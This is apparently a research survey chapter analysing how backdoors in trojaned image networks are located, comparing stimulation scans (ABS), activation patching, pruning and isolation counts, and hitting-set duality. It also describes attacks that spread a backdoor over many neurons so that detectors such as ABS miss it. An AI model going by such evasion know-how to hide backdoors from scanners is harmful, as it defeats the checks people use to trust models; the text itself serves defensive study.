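Some searches for backups have found none. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed from four models the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things, then repeated the search on what was left. It found no compact substitute, although the method could have missed a widely distributed one.

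*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a mixed result for induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. Removing the five strongest heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit, depending on the model. In the four models where those five mattered by themselves, the damage from removing them plus the damage from removing the rest of their group was well over the damage from removing the whole group at once. This is a negative interaction, as in the AND pair, so the two parts depended on each other more than they substituted for each other in those models.

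## Activating units on clean images

The hardest choice in a stimulation test is how strongly to activate the chosen units, because many ordinary units can also change the predicted label of a clean image if activated strongly enough.

### Sweeping one unit

The experiment on a single unit has six steps:

1. Run a clean picture from a non-target class through the network. Record the activation of every unit in the chosen layer and the score of every label.
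2. Hold the layer's other units at their recorded values.
3. Set the chosen unit to a series of values, from zero to well above the recorded one.
4. For each value, run only the later layers and record every label's score again.
5. Repeat with pictures from the other non-target classes.
6. Do the same with randomly chosen units, and with a network of the same design trained without the backdoor.

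For a channel, the experimenter also has to decide which positions in the grid to change. Suppose a small trigger in one corner raises 4 positions of an 8 × 8 grid to a certain level, and the next operation averages over the grid. Setting all 64 positions to that level supplies sixteen times as much activity as the trigger does. The experimenter can avoid this by changing only the positions that the trigger affects.

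Artificial brain stimulation (ABS), Liu and colleagues' scanner, sweeps through a network's neurons and requires no knowledge of the trigger or whether one exists. It needs only one clean image per label because, if a trigger works on every image, the neurons behind it should raise the target label's score whichever image the scan starts from.

Liu and colleagues analyse a convolutional layer by converting it to an equivalent fully connected one, in which every position of every channel is a separate neuron. They count millions of neurons in their largest networks. Such a neuron is much smaller than a channel, so several neurons on a list could belong to the same channel.

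### The neuron stimulation function

Liu and colleagues define the neuron stimulation function Zᵢ(x) as the score of label i when the stimulated neuron has value x. In a network of rectified units, the graph of Zᵢ consists of straight segments. Each unit in the next layer receives wx + c, where w is its weight from the stimulated neuron and c is the sum of the contributions that the experimenter holds fixed. Its output, max(0, wx + c), is flat on one side of the turning point x = −c/w and sloped on the other. Each unit in the following layer adds several such outputs, which again gives straight segments, and its cut-off at zero can add more turning points.

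In a small invented example, the stimulated neuron feeds two units:

g = max(0, x − 2)

h = max(0, x − 5)

The target label's score is 3g − 4h, and the true label scores 6 throughout.

| x | g | h | Target score | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | true (tie) |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 9 | target |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 6 | true (tie) |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | true |
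| 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 | true |

The network gives the target label only when x is between 4 and 8. An experimenter who set the neuron to 10, assuming that higher activation works better, would miss the effect. So would one who tried only 0, 2 and 14, because the target label's score is 0 at all three values.

The turning points can be calculated exactly, layer by layer, but with N neurons in each of k later layers there can be up to Nᵏ. Real networks have far fewer, yet the exact method still took hours on a complex network. ABS therefore samples the curve. It starts at the neuron's value on the clean picture and moves in both directions. Three neighbouring samples that do not lie on a line indicate a bend, so ABS takes more samples between them. It also staggers the sample points for different labels, because a narrow peak missed on one label's curve may coincide with a visible bend on another's.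 With sampling, the stimulation stage took 35 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 network and five hours for a large face-recognition network.

ABS stops increasing the activation once the slopes have stayed constant over a run of increasingly wide steps. Beyond the last turning point every curve is a straight line. If that line slopes upwards, the score has no maximum, and the largest rise depends on where the sweep ended. This happens with each trigger unit in the twenty-unit network, which adds x to the target's score at every value of x.

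### From curves to suspects

ABS then reduces all these curves to one number per neuron. For neuron n and label i, let

rise(n, i) = min over pictures p of [max over x of Zᵢ(x) − Zᵢ(recorded value)]

where the pictures come from every class except i. The neuron's score is its largest rise for any label minus its second largest. Three invented neurons illustrate both parts of the calculation:

| Neuron | Rise in its best label on three pictures | Smallest of the three | Smallest rise in the second-best label | Score |
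|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9, 8, 10 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Q | 10, 9, 11 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| R | 15, 1, 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

R has the highest average rise, but it barely affects one of the pictures, so it is a poor candidate for a backdoor that works on all of them. Q raises its best label more consistently than P does, but it also raises a second label almost as much. Liu and colleagues found a neuron like Q in a CIFAR-10 network that raised labels 0 and 7 by similar amounts. They suggest it represented a feature common to both classes.

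The score measures how far a label rises, not whether it ends up highest, so a neuron can have a high score and still fail the stimulation test. If the true label leads by 12 on all three pictures, stimulating P changes none of the answers. An experimenter who wants a stimulation count has to go back to the curves and find the share of pictures on which the target label is highest.

### Reconstructing a trigger

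Many neurons that represent ordinary features also strongly raise one label's output, so ABS runs a second test on the ten neurons with the highest scores. For each, it searches for a pattern to stamp on the picture that raises the neuron's activation, leaves the layer's other neurons unchanged, and covers little of the picture (at most 6% in most of the experiments). The search uses 30% of the available clean pictures. ABS then stamps the pattern on the remaining pictures and counts how many receive the suspected target label.

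The reasoning is that a backdoor neuron responds to something an attacker can add to any picture, so a search should be able to find it. Ordinary neurons share much of their input with their neighbours, so a pattern that raises one neuron's activation also disturbs the others, which Liu and colleagues call confounding.

They tested ABS on 177 trojaned networks and 144 clean ones, covering seven network designs and six datasets. The triggers included coloured shapes, faint changes to the whole picture and photographic filters. On most of the trojaned networks, the reconstructed trigger converted between 90% and 100% of the test pictures. The lowest figure was 77%, for a network that locates and classifies traffic signs, with a picture of a bomb as its trigger.

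Liu and colleagues also report how many neurons were compromised, averaged over the networks of each design. For CIFAR-10:

| Network | Compromised neurons | Proportional increase in activation, compromised | Largest such increase, other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network | 5.3 | 102 | 7.6 |
| VGG | 3.1 | 10.74 | 5.76 |
| ResNet32 | 3.9 | 4.86 | 0.83 |
| ResNet110 | 3.7 | 5.15 | 1.38 |

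The last two columns give how much the reconstructed trigger increased the neuron's activation, as a multiple of the original activation. On the other datasets, the average number of compromised neurons ranged from 2.0 to 8.0.

ABS examined only ten candidate neurons per network, so it could find at most ten compromised neurons in each. In the twenty-unit network, where all the trigger units are equally involved, it would find at most half of them. The 5.3 therefore doesn't measure the size of the backdoor or the number of neurons that have to act together.

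Liu and colleagues used the success rates of reconstructed triggers, not stimulation, to decide which candidate neurons were compromised. They counted every candidate whose trigger had a success rate within five percentage points of the best one's. The best candidate always qualifies, so this rule identifies at least one compromised neuron in any network, even a clean one. The resulting figures are therefore meaningful only for networks already known to be trojaned.

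The average suggests that about five of the ten candidates each led separately to a working trigger. Although this looks like redundancy, it does not show that any one neuron can force the target label at a realistic level, because a pattern on the image can change the activity of many neurons at once, despite the penalty for doing so. In the twenty-unit network, a search that started from one trigger unit might well recover the real trigger, which activates all twenty. That trigger would succeed even though the starting unit supplies only a seventh of the activity needed to beat the true label.

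Liu and colleagues also repeated the search on fifteen trojaned networks of the first design, this time raising the activations of all of a network's compromised neurons together. The resulting triggers looked no better than those found from one neuron, and both kinds had very high success rates, as one would expect if the neurons all respond to the same trigger.

### Levels that no picture produces

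A neuron may force a label only at an activation that no input produces. Liu and colleagues give an example from a trojaned MNIST network, in which an ordinary neuron and a compromised one had similar stimulation curves and both became candidates. The ordinary neuron never rose above 1.8 on any input, including the poisoned ones, and at 1.8 it did not raise the label's score at all. A poisoned input drove the compromised neuron to 10.4.

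An experimenter who has the trigger can check this by recording each unit's activation on clean and triggered pictures and marking both ranges on its stimulation curve. If the network outputs the target label only at activations beyond both ranges, the result describes how the later layers respond to an artificial input, but gives no reason to think that the backdoor uses the unit that way. For the trigger units of the twenty-unit network, the mark would be at 1 and the label would change just above 6.

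Overdriving a unit can also hide its dependence on another unit. In the AND pair, unit A at its natural level produces the target label only when B is also active, but at twice that level it can produce the label alone. A sweep with no upper limit would therefore make A and B look like two independent backdoor units.

A value that a unit can reach may still be unrealistic when combined with the other units' values. The sweep holds the rest of the layer at its clean values, but a real image that drives one unit to 10 may always change other units too. If those changes lower the target label's score, stimulation overstates what the unit can do, and if they raise it, stimulation understates the trigger's effect.

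### Units for an ordinary class feature

A unit can pass the stimulation test at a natural level and still have nothing to do with a backdoor. In clean CIFAR-10 networks, ABS sometimes reconstructed a "trigger" that sent up to 80% of other pictures to one class, the highest figure for any clean network. Two of these patterns, which looked like antlers, made the network classify pictures as deer. Most of the dataset's deer pictures show antlers, so the networks had learned to treat antlers as very strong evidence of a deer. Of the twenty clean VGG networks, two reached 80% and most were below 65%.

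Activating such a unit does produce the label, so the sufficiency claim is true of it, but this doesn't show that an attacker put the unit there. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether the reconstructed pattern already occurs in ordinary pictures of the target class. If the trigger is known, a more direct check is to measure how much it changes the unit's activation. A unit that detects antlers should barely respond to a white square. If it does respond, the backdoor may be working through the target class's own features, in which case the unit is part of both the backdoor and the normal recognition of that class.

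How surprising a success rate is depends on the task. Liu and colleagues scanned thirty downloaded networks of unknown origin, fifteen that estimate age and fifteen that classify gender. In one age network, a reconstructed pattern moved 88.1% of pictures into the 25–32 group, while the next highest figure for an age network was 57%. In one gender network, a pattern caused 85.9% of pictures to be classified as female, but the other gender networks ranged from 55% to 83%. With only two labels, it is evidently not hard to push most pictures into one of them. The age network is therefore the suspicious one, although its pattern could also come from a fault in training.

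### When one neuron is not enough

ABS assumes that stimulating one neuron on its own can raise the target label's output. Liu and colleagues say that this assumption held for every trojaned network they studied but might not hold for more advanced attacks. Veldanda and Garg point out that a backdoor can depend on a conjunction of features, so that several neurons have to be active together, and they report that ABS failed on a network with such a backdoor.

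Liu and colleagues had tried to break the assumption themselves. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with three versions of an added penalty meant to spread the backdoor's effect over many neurons, and strengthened the penalty until clean accuracy had dropped by about three points or the penalty term was close to zero. The attack success rate stayed at 100%. ABS still detected all of these networks, but it had to examine the top 40 candidates instead of the top 10. The backdoor neurons had evidently become harder to distinguish by their stimulation curves, so a count based on ten candidates can miss many of them.

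Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) got less favourable results in an independent test, reported in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. They ran the published ABS code on networks trained to recognise CIFAR-10 objects or German traffic signs. The triggers were simple white shapes covering 3.5% of the picture, well within the range ABS is meant to handle. When 11% of the training pictures were poisoned, the backdoors worked more than 99% of the time, but ABS missed them. Its reconstructed triggers succeeded about as often on these networks as on clean ones. ABS did detect backdoors when half of the training pictures were poisoned.

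This is hard to reconcile with the original results, which cover poisoning rates of 1%, 9% and 50%. Liu and colleagues give one success rate for each group of three networks, and Qiu and colleagues note that these figures agree with their own only if each is the best rate in its group.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it over many that must act together. They give the same explanation for ABS's failure when they limited how far training could move each weight from its value in a clean network. But they measured only how often the reconstructed triggers worked. A low rate could mean that no single neuron is sufficient, that a sufficient neuron ranked outside the top ten, or that the search for a pattern failed. Someone who has the trigger could distinguish these cases without reconstructing anything,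 by stimulating the most trigger-responsive units one at a time and then in groups. Until that is done, the study is good evidence that ABS can miss an ordinary backdoor but weak evidence about how many units the backdoor uses.

### Joint stimulation at recorded levels

Activating several units together at the levels they reach when the trigger is present avoids both overdrive and the one-neuron assumption. The procedure needs the trigger:

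1. Run the triggered picture T(x) through the network and record the activations of the units in S.
2. Run the clean picture x and replace the activations of those units with the recorded ones.
3. Count how many pictures receive the target label.

In the earlier notation, this measures the share of images x for which f(x; S := F_S(T(x))) = t, where F_S(T(x)) denotes the recorded activations. Researchers call the method activation patching. It reverses the removal test, which replaced a unit's triggered value with its paired clean value.

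In the twenty-unit network, this gives the natural-level count of 7. No single unit can pass, because none can exceed 1.

Joint patching also has a known end point to check against, unlike a sweep of one unit. If S contains the whole layer and no connection bypasses that layer, the later layers receive exactly what they would have received from the triggered image, so the curve must end at the ordinary attack success rate. If it ends elsewhere, that points to a mistake in the code or a path around the layer.

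Patching can lower activations as well as raise them. Suppose the trigger covers part of the object, so that the units supporting the true label contribute 4 instead of 6. If S includes those units, 5 trigger units are enough to change the prediction, compared with 7 if S contains only trigger units. Experimenters should therefore report whether S includes units that the trigger suppresses, because a count of 5 partly reflects the lost evidence for the true label.

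The closest recent study of image networks stimulates a whole layer instead of selected units. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, worked with networks that divide a picture into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. One extra token, the class token, collects information from the patches, and the network reads its answer from that token. For each layer, they calculated the average change that the trigger makes:

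r = average over x of [activations on T(x) − activations on x]

They added r to the activations of clean images and counted how many moved to the target class. They then subtracted r from the activations of triggered images and counted how many regained their original label. The results below are averages over the 33 networks in which the ordinary attack succeeded at least 90% of the time.

| Tokens changed | Clean pictures given the target label after adding r | Triggered pictures given their original label after subtracting r |
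|---|---|---|
| Class token only | 67.6% | 21.3% |
| All tokens | 93.7% | 53.8% |

Adding the trigger's average effect to every token worked almost as well as the trigger itself, which succeeded on 97.7% of pictures. Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune the strength of the intervention. In each network, they used the one layer where the two success rates together rose most from the layer before. This layer could differ between networks, so the averages do not describe any particular depth.

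Adding r works better than subtracting it, but the two columns are not directly comparable. A picture counts in the second column only if the network picks the correct label from all the classes, which it does for only 82.8% of clean pictures. The trigger may also have distorted or hidden parts of the picture that the network needs to classify it. Subtracting r from the class token alone leaves the trigger's effect in the patches, and later layers can copy it back into the class token, which could explain why this subtraction restores the correct label for so few pictures.

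In a stronger intervention, Karayalçin and colleagues altered the weights so that no layer could write along the direction r. Average attack success fell to 6.7%, while clean accuracy stayed almost unchanged at 82.0%, which supports the idea that r matters. The remaining success came mainly from one dataset, with a type of attack that blends a fixed image into the whole picture.

The stimulation result explains more at some layers than at others. For triggers with a fixed pattern, changing all tokens worked best in the earliest layers, where it is close to adding the trigger to the image. Forcing the target label this way confirms that the trigger works but shows little about how. Changing the class token is more informative, because it had no effect in early layers and then became effective over a span of two or three layers, at a depth that varied with the attack. By that depth, the network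 had evidently gathered the trigger's effect into the token it uses for its answer.

The study doesn't count how many units must be stimulated, because r can involve every number in a token. Karayalçin and colleagues note that features in these networks need not line up with individual units, so even a single direction could require changing hundreds of units slightly. Whether setting a small number of convolutional channels to their recorded levels would work as well is a separate question. One could test this by patching the channels in order of how much the trigger changes them and plotting the share of pictures that receive the target label.

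### Disturbing every unit at once

Wu and Wang find units for pruning by making small proportional changes, which also work as a kind of stimulation that requires neither the trigger nor a list of suspect units. They tested this on three 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks: one clean, one with a fixed trigger, and one with a trigger that varies between pictures. They chose the changes over 300 small steps to cause as many errors on clean pictures as possible, without favouring any particular wrong label.

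With changes of the same size, the trojaned networks made more errors than the clean one, and most of their errors were misclassifications as the target label. The clean network's errors tended towards a different class.

Class size alone could have caused this bias, because poisoning left the target class with 7,250 training pictures and each of the others with 4,750. Wu and Wang therefore trained another clean network with the same imbalance. Its error rate was close to that of the first clean network, and it gave the target label to far fewer pictures than the trojaned network. They also tested a clean-label attack, which leaves the classes equal in size, and most of the errors again went to the target class. These controls make it likely that the bias comes from the backdoor.

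Their explanation is that the changes switch on backdoor units that are dormant on clean pictures. This is plausible, but small proportional changes to a dormant unit cannot do much alone. Raising an activation of 0.05 by 10% gives 0.055. If a unit's weighted input and its bias are both negative, no such change will make its output positive. The effect has to build up across layers. Seventeen successive 10% increases multiply a signal by about five. The changes may also weaken the units that support the true label. In the twenty-unit network, removing that support leaves the true label and the target tied at 0, so even slight activity in a trigger unit would decide the result.

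ABS changes one neuron by a large amount and leaves the others alone, while Wu and Wang change every unit by a small proportion, some upwards and some downwards. Their result supports the claim that some small disturbance across the network's units produces the target label without a trigger. It does not show how many units are needed, since all 4,810 may have contributed. To find out, an experimenter could record which units become more active on clean images under the disturbance and their levels of activity, restore the original parameters, and stimulate only those units at the recorded levels.

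## Two different counts from one trojaned network

Wang and colleagues ran an isolation test and a removal test on the same layer. The attack still worked when they kept only the top 1% of the layer's neurons, but in their traffic-sign network they had to remove about 30% of the layer to stop it.

### The isolation and removal results

The traffic-sign network sorts pictures into 43 classes. It has six convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, and an output layer. The trigger is a small white square in the bottom right corner of the picture. Before any intervention, the network gave the target label to 97.40% of triggered pictures and classified 96.51% of clean pictures correctly.

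Both tests used the second-to-last layer, the one with 512 neurons:

1. Run clean and triggered pictures through the network and record each neuron's activation.
2. Rank the neurons by how much their activation differs between the two kinds of picture.
3. For the isolation test, keep the top 1% and set the rest to zero. For the removal test, set neurons to zero from the top of the ranking downwards until the network stops responding to the trigger.

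The neuron ranking for the removal test used a reconstructed trigger, the smallest pattern a search could find that makes the network give clean pictures the target label. Removing 30% of the neurons brought attack success to nearly 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 points, to about 91.5%. The original trigger's success rate fell in a similar way as neurons were removed.

In a layer of 512 neurons, 1% is about 5 and 30% is about 154. The figure of 5 is less well supported, because Wang and colleagues report the isolation result in one sentence about their networks in general, and say only that the attack "still works", without giving a success rate.

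They repeated the removal test on three other networks with the same kind of backdoor:

| Network | Neurons in the layer | 1% of them | Share removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 512 | 5 | 30% | nearly 0% |
| MNIST digits | 512 | 5 | 10–30% | 0% |
| PubFig (65 faces) | 4,096 | 41 | 10–30% | 0% |
| YouTube Face (1,283 faces) | 160 | 1 or 2 | not stated | 1.6% |

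Repair reduced clean accuracy most in the YouTube Face network, from 97.55% to 81.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to the small layer, in which clean and backdoor neurons are heavily mixed.

The experiment also included a network with a different kind of backdoor, the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen internal neurons. Removing 30% of the layer's neurons cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked on 87.3% of pictures. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many neurons must be removed from that network to reach a 5% threshold.

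A later result from Wu and Wang agrees with the removal count. Their MNIST network had the same numbers of convolutional channels and fully connected neurons as the one here, and they pruned 150 of the fully connected neurons, or 29% of the layer, using a different ranking. Like the other later pruning studies described above, theirs measured removal but not isolation, so it does not test the 1% figure.

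### The last convolutional layer

Wang and colleagues then tried pruning other layers and got the best results with the last convolutional layer. Removing at most 8% of its neurons brought attack success below 1% in all four networks and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

Wang and colleagues do not say whether a "neuron" in a convolutional layer is a whole channel or a single position in a channel's grid. They list 128 channels for this layer in the traffic-sign network, so if a neuron is a channel, they removed at most 10. If a neuron is a position and each grid had 4 × 4 positions, the layer would have 2,048 neurons, and 8% would be 164, slightly more than the number of fully connected neurons they had to remove.

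Channels are the more likely meaning, because the paper's tables describe every layer by its number of channels, even the fully connected ones. Wu and Wang also stopped the attack on their MNIST network by pruning two of its 48 convolutional channels. In the corresponding network here, 8% of the last convolutional layer's 32 channels is about two and a half, so the limit would be two. It would be 6 of 80 for the YouTube Face network and 40 of 512 for PubFig.

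On that reading, the count for the traffic-sign network drops from 154 to at most 10 when the experimenter moves a short way back towards the input, so the 154 neurons are unlikely to be independent backups. Each receives input from the whole convolutional layer, and a few channels that respond to the white square could drive them all. If one channel fed all the trigger units in the twenty-unit network, removing that channel would stop the attack, but an experimenter working one layer later would still have to remove fourteen units to stop it.

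In the YouTube Face network, the last convolutional layer and the layer before it each feed a separate set of fully connected neurons, and the network adds the two sets together. Signals can therefore bypass the last convolutional layer. Pruning that layer still stopped the attack, so any trigger signal that bypassed it was too weak to produce the target label by itself.

### When any k of n units are enough

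Suppose a layer contains n equal trigger units, and the attack works whenever at least k of them are active. The isolation count is k. Removing m units leaves n − m, and the attack fails once fewer than k are left. The smallest m for which this happens is

removal count = n − k + 1

Reliability engineers call this arrangement a k-out-of-n system. For example, if a plant has five pumps and needs any three of them working, it stops when a third pump breaks.

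With k = 5 and a removal count of 154, the formula gives n = 154 + 5 − 1 = 158. On this reading, about 31% of the layer carries the backdoor, and any five of those neurons can produce the target label. The two published figures then describe the same group of neurons and do not conflict.

The formula also sets a limit when the units are unequal, as long as adding a unit never makes a working attack fail. If the smallest set that stops the attack has m units, removing any m − 1 units leaves the attack working. Any n − m + 1 units are therefore sufficient, so k is at most n − m + 1, and n is at least m + k − 1. If 5 and 154 were the true minimum counts, the backdoor would have to involve at least 158 neurons.

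### The rule behind the two counts

The k-of-n case is an instance of a general rule about sufficient sets and removal sets. Call a set of units sufficient if the attack works when only those units remain, and minimal if no smaller part of it would do. A hitting set is one that shares at least one member with every set in a given collection. The rule is:

*If adding units never hurts the attack, the minimal sets whose removal stops it are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets.*

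Removing a set R of units fails to stop the attack exactly when the remaining units are sufficient. A sufficient set stays sufficient when units are added, so this happens exactly when the remaining units include some minimal sufficient set, that is, when R contains no unit from that set. Removing R therefore stops the attack if and only if R contains at least one unit from every minimal sufficient set. The minimal sets that do this are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets.

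In the k-of-n case, every group of k units is a minimal sufficient set. To include at least one unit from each group, R must leave out fewer than k units, so it must contain at least n − k + 1.

Reliability engineers call the two families path sets, which keep a system running, and cut sets, whose failure brings it down. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove the same relation for a classifier's input features in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, building on work by Reiter in the 1980s. Sufficient sets fix a prediction whatever values the other features take. Contrastive sets are the smallest groups of features that can change the prediction when the others stay as they are.

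Their running example is a classifier that predicts whether someone reads or skips a book. It predicts "skips" for long books, and "reads" for short ones if the thread is new or the author is known. For a short book in a new thread by a known author, Ignatiev and colleagues give {short, new thread} as the only minimal sufficient set. By the rule, the thread alone would then be a contrastive set, but a short follow-up by a known author still gets "reads". They missed a second sufficient set, {short, known author}. The minimal hitting sets of the two are {length} and {thread, author}, and changing the length alone, or the thread and author together, does turn the prediction to "skips". This error in the example does not affect their theorem.

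*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal contrastive set. For units, this means that complete lists of minimal isolation sets and minimal removal sets would include the same units overall. In the 158-neuron reading, every neuron belongs to some group of five and to some group of 154, so the two experiments need different numbers of units at once but involve the same units.

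Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the rule to the internal components of neural networks. They call a set of components a "blocking set" if removing it breaks every circuit, and prove that the smallest hitting set of all blocking sets is a smallest possible circuit, and vice versa. Their proof needs the same condition, that adding components to a circuit never breaks it.

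### Where the condition fails

Zero ablation can easily break this condition. The twenty-unit network's isolation count of 1 is an example, because adding back the units that support the true label makes the attack fail.

The rule then gives a wrong answer. The minimal sufficient sets are the twenty single trigger units, so hitting all of them would mean removing all twenty, but removing fourteen is enough. Working backwards also fails, because the formula gives a group of 14 units for an isolation count of 1 and a removal count of 14, when there are 20.

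Using paired clean values as the replacement fixes this. The true label then keeps its score of 6 during the isolation test, and the isolation count becomes 7. The counts add up to 21, and the formula returns the correct 20.

If no connection bypasses the layer, an isolation test with these paired clean values is also the same intervention as joint stimulation at recorded levels. In both, the chosen units have their triggered values and the rest have their clean ones.

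Hadad and colleagues restore the condition with a stricter test. They accept a circuit only if it keeps working for every value the removed components could take over a continuous range of inputs. They show that adding components to such a circuit never breaks it, as long as any mixture of allowed activations is also allowed.

### Four explanations for 5 and 154

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to "massive redundancy", meaning that lower-ranked neurons can still trigger the backdoor after the top 1% are removed. If the isolation result holds for the traffic-sign network, their two results together show some redundancy, because the top five neurons and the remaining 507 can each produce the target label without the other group. The redundant neurons must work in parallel, since only the output layer follows this one and there are no later hidden units to compensate.

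What remains open is how much of the gap redundancy explains. Three other features of the experiment could produce much of it.

Isolating five of the 512 neurons sets the other 507 to zero, which removes nearly all the activity that supports the other 42 labels. The three invented layers below all fit the published results, since each has a removal count of 154 and in each, any five trigger units pass the isolation test when the other neurons are set to zero.

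| Trigger units | Score for the true label | Where that score comes from | Isolation count with zeros | Units needed against a normal picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 4 | constants in the output layer | 5 | 5 |
| 200 | 46 | other neurons in the layer | 1 | 47 |
| 300 | 146 | other neurons in the layer | 1 | 147 |

Only the first layer is the five-of-158 network. In the other layers, five trigger units would be far too few to change the label of an ordinary picture.

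Activation levels in the paper give some reason to doubt that five neurons would be enough in the intact first layer. In the traffic-sign network, the top 1% of neurons averaged 304.05 on pictures with the original trigger and 42.86 on clean ones, or 14% as much. If all 158 neurons behaved like this, a clean picture would produce as much activity as about 22 fully triggered neurons (158 × 0.14). If five were enough in the intact layer, the network would then give every clean picture the target label. Either the lower-ranked neurons are much quieter on clean pictures, or the intact layer contains a lot of competing evidence that the isolation test removed.

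The same figures suggest that the isolation test should also be run on clean pictures, a control the one-sentence report does not mention. Each output score is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant. If only five neurons remain and all five drop to 14% of their triggered level, every weighted sum shrinks in the same proportion, and the highest score stays the highest unless the constants are large enough to change the order. Clean pictures could therefore receive the target label too, and if they do, the test provides little evidence about the trigger.

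The two tests used different thresholds. Removal had to bring the success rate nearly to zero, whereas isolation only required that the attack "still works". The attack fails last on pictures with little evidence for the true label, so these pictures raise the removal count. Suppose the layer has 200 trigger units and the true label's score is spread evenly between 46 and 146 over the test pictures. The success rate falls to 50% after 104 removals, to 5% after 149, and to 0 after 154.

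The hitting-set rule needs a single criterion for both families. If isolation must reach 90% and removal must go below 5%, a set of units that gives a rate of 40% is not sufficient, but the backdoor does not count as stopped either. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) proves an initial duality result for features that fix a prediction only with a stated probability. In that result, the opposing sets must change the prediction with a probability tied to the stated one.

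The figure of 158 could be too high or too low, because the different thresholds inflate the sum of the two counts, while deleting competing evidence lowers the figure.

Neither set was shown to be minimal. One per cent is a round number, and perhaps two or three neurons would have been enough. The size of the group would barely change, since any k from 1 to 5 gives an n from 154 to 158.

The removal set matters far more. Its ranking measures how strongly a neuron responds to the trigger but does not account for the neuron's weight in the target label's score, so a neuron can rank high and have almost no effect on the answer. If only 60 of the 154 were needed, the formula would give 64 neurons instead of 158. The loss of five points of clean accuracy also suggests that the set included neurons the network uses for ordinary signs.

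When Wang and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning to this network, its accuracy dropped rapidly. The backdoor neurons' activity on clean inputs may explain this. Fine-Pruning removes the least active neurons first, and the backdoor neurons, with an average clean activation of 42.86, may not come early in that order.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

All four explanations can be true together, and each predicts something different. The reruns need to use the same network, layer, and test pictures, with a ranking based on the original trigger.

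| Explanation | Rerun | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | isolate the neurons ranked 6–10, then 11–15, and so on, with the rest at their clean values | many separate groups of five pass |
| Deleted competing evidence | isolate the top five twice, with the rest at zero and then at their clean values | the attack works with zeros and fails with clean values |
| Different thresholds | plot the whole isolation curve and the whole removal curve, and read both counts at the same success rate | the gap narrows |
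| Sets not minimal | remove members of the five one by one, and restore members of the 154 one by one | either set shrinks |

If the 158 neurons are equal and any five are enough, the experimenter should find in the redundancy rerun 31 separate groups of five that each pass, with three neurons left over. If only the first group passes, the top five neurons are not interchangeable with the rest.

This rerun needs clean values because, if zeros were used instead, the layer of 200 trigger units in the earlier table would yield 40 passing groups, even though no group of five could outweigh a normal picture.

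The threshold rerun takes almost no compute in this layer. The output scores are weighted sums of the 512 activations, so an experimenter who has saved those activations for each picture can calculate both curves from the output weights, without running the rest of the network again.

### Top neurons for the original and reconstructed triggers

Wang and colleagues also compared the top 1% of neurons for the original trigger with the top 1% for the reconstructed one. They divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one of them. The second column below converts this ratio into the share of each set also found in the other, assuming the sets are the same size. The remaining columns give the average activation of the top 1% over 1,000 pictures.

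| Network | Overlap ratio | Share in common | Clean pictures | Reconstructed trigger | Original trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.892 | 94% | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 |
| MNIST | 0.807 | 89% | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
| PubFig | 0.775 | 87% | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 |
| YouTube Face | 0.583 | 74% | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 |
| Trojan Watermark | 0.117 | 21% | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 |
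| Trojan Square | 0.104 | 19% | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 |

The 0.892 for traffic signs is presumably an average over several comparisons, because a single comparison of two sets of five neurons can only give a ratio of 1, 0.667, 0.429, 0.25, 0.111 or 0. If so, the top five were not always the same neurons. For example, the average would be 0.892 if about two-thirds of the comparisons gave identical sets and the rest gave sets that differed by one neuron.

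In the two Trojan networks, both triggers work but share about a fifth of their top neurons. If the top 1% is sufficient for each trigger, these networks have at least two sufficient sets with few neurons in common. Removing 30% of the layer in Trojan Square nearly stopped one trigger and barely affected the other, which also suggests this.

But explaining 5 and 154 requires a different kind of alternative. The two Trojan sets belong to different patterns on the picture, whereas redundancy in the traffic-sign network would mean that a single pattern activates many sufficient groups at once. The high overlap there shows that the two triggers use nearly the same top neurons, but gives no information about the 150 or so ranked below them.

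Another experiment in the paper shows that different triggers can share part of their mechanism. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network to respond to nine white squares in nine positions, all with the same target label. One round of reconstructing a trigger and retraining the network against it disabled only one of the nine. Three rounds brought all nine below 5%, so at least one round must have weakened several triggers. Since retraining changes every layer, the result does not show which neurons the triggers shared.

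### The difficulty of finding the smallest sets

"Minimal" can mean several things, and the cost of establishing it varies enormously. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four versions. For the top five neurons, they would require the following:

| Version | Requirement | Isolation tests for the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one member whose loss stops the attack | 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | losing any single member stops the attack | 5 |
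| Subset-minimal | losing any group of members stops the attack | 31 |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller sufficient set exists anywhere in the layer | about 2.85 billion |

One of the 31 tests sets all five neurons to zero to show which label the output layer's constants produce by themselves. The last figure is the number of ways to choose one to four neurons from 512. Checking a removal count of 154 in the same way would mean testing all of the about 10¹³⁴ possible sets of 153 neurons.

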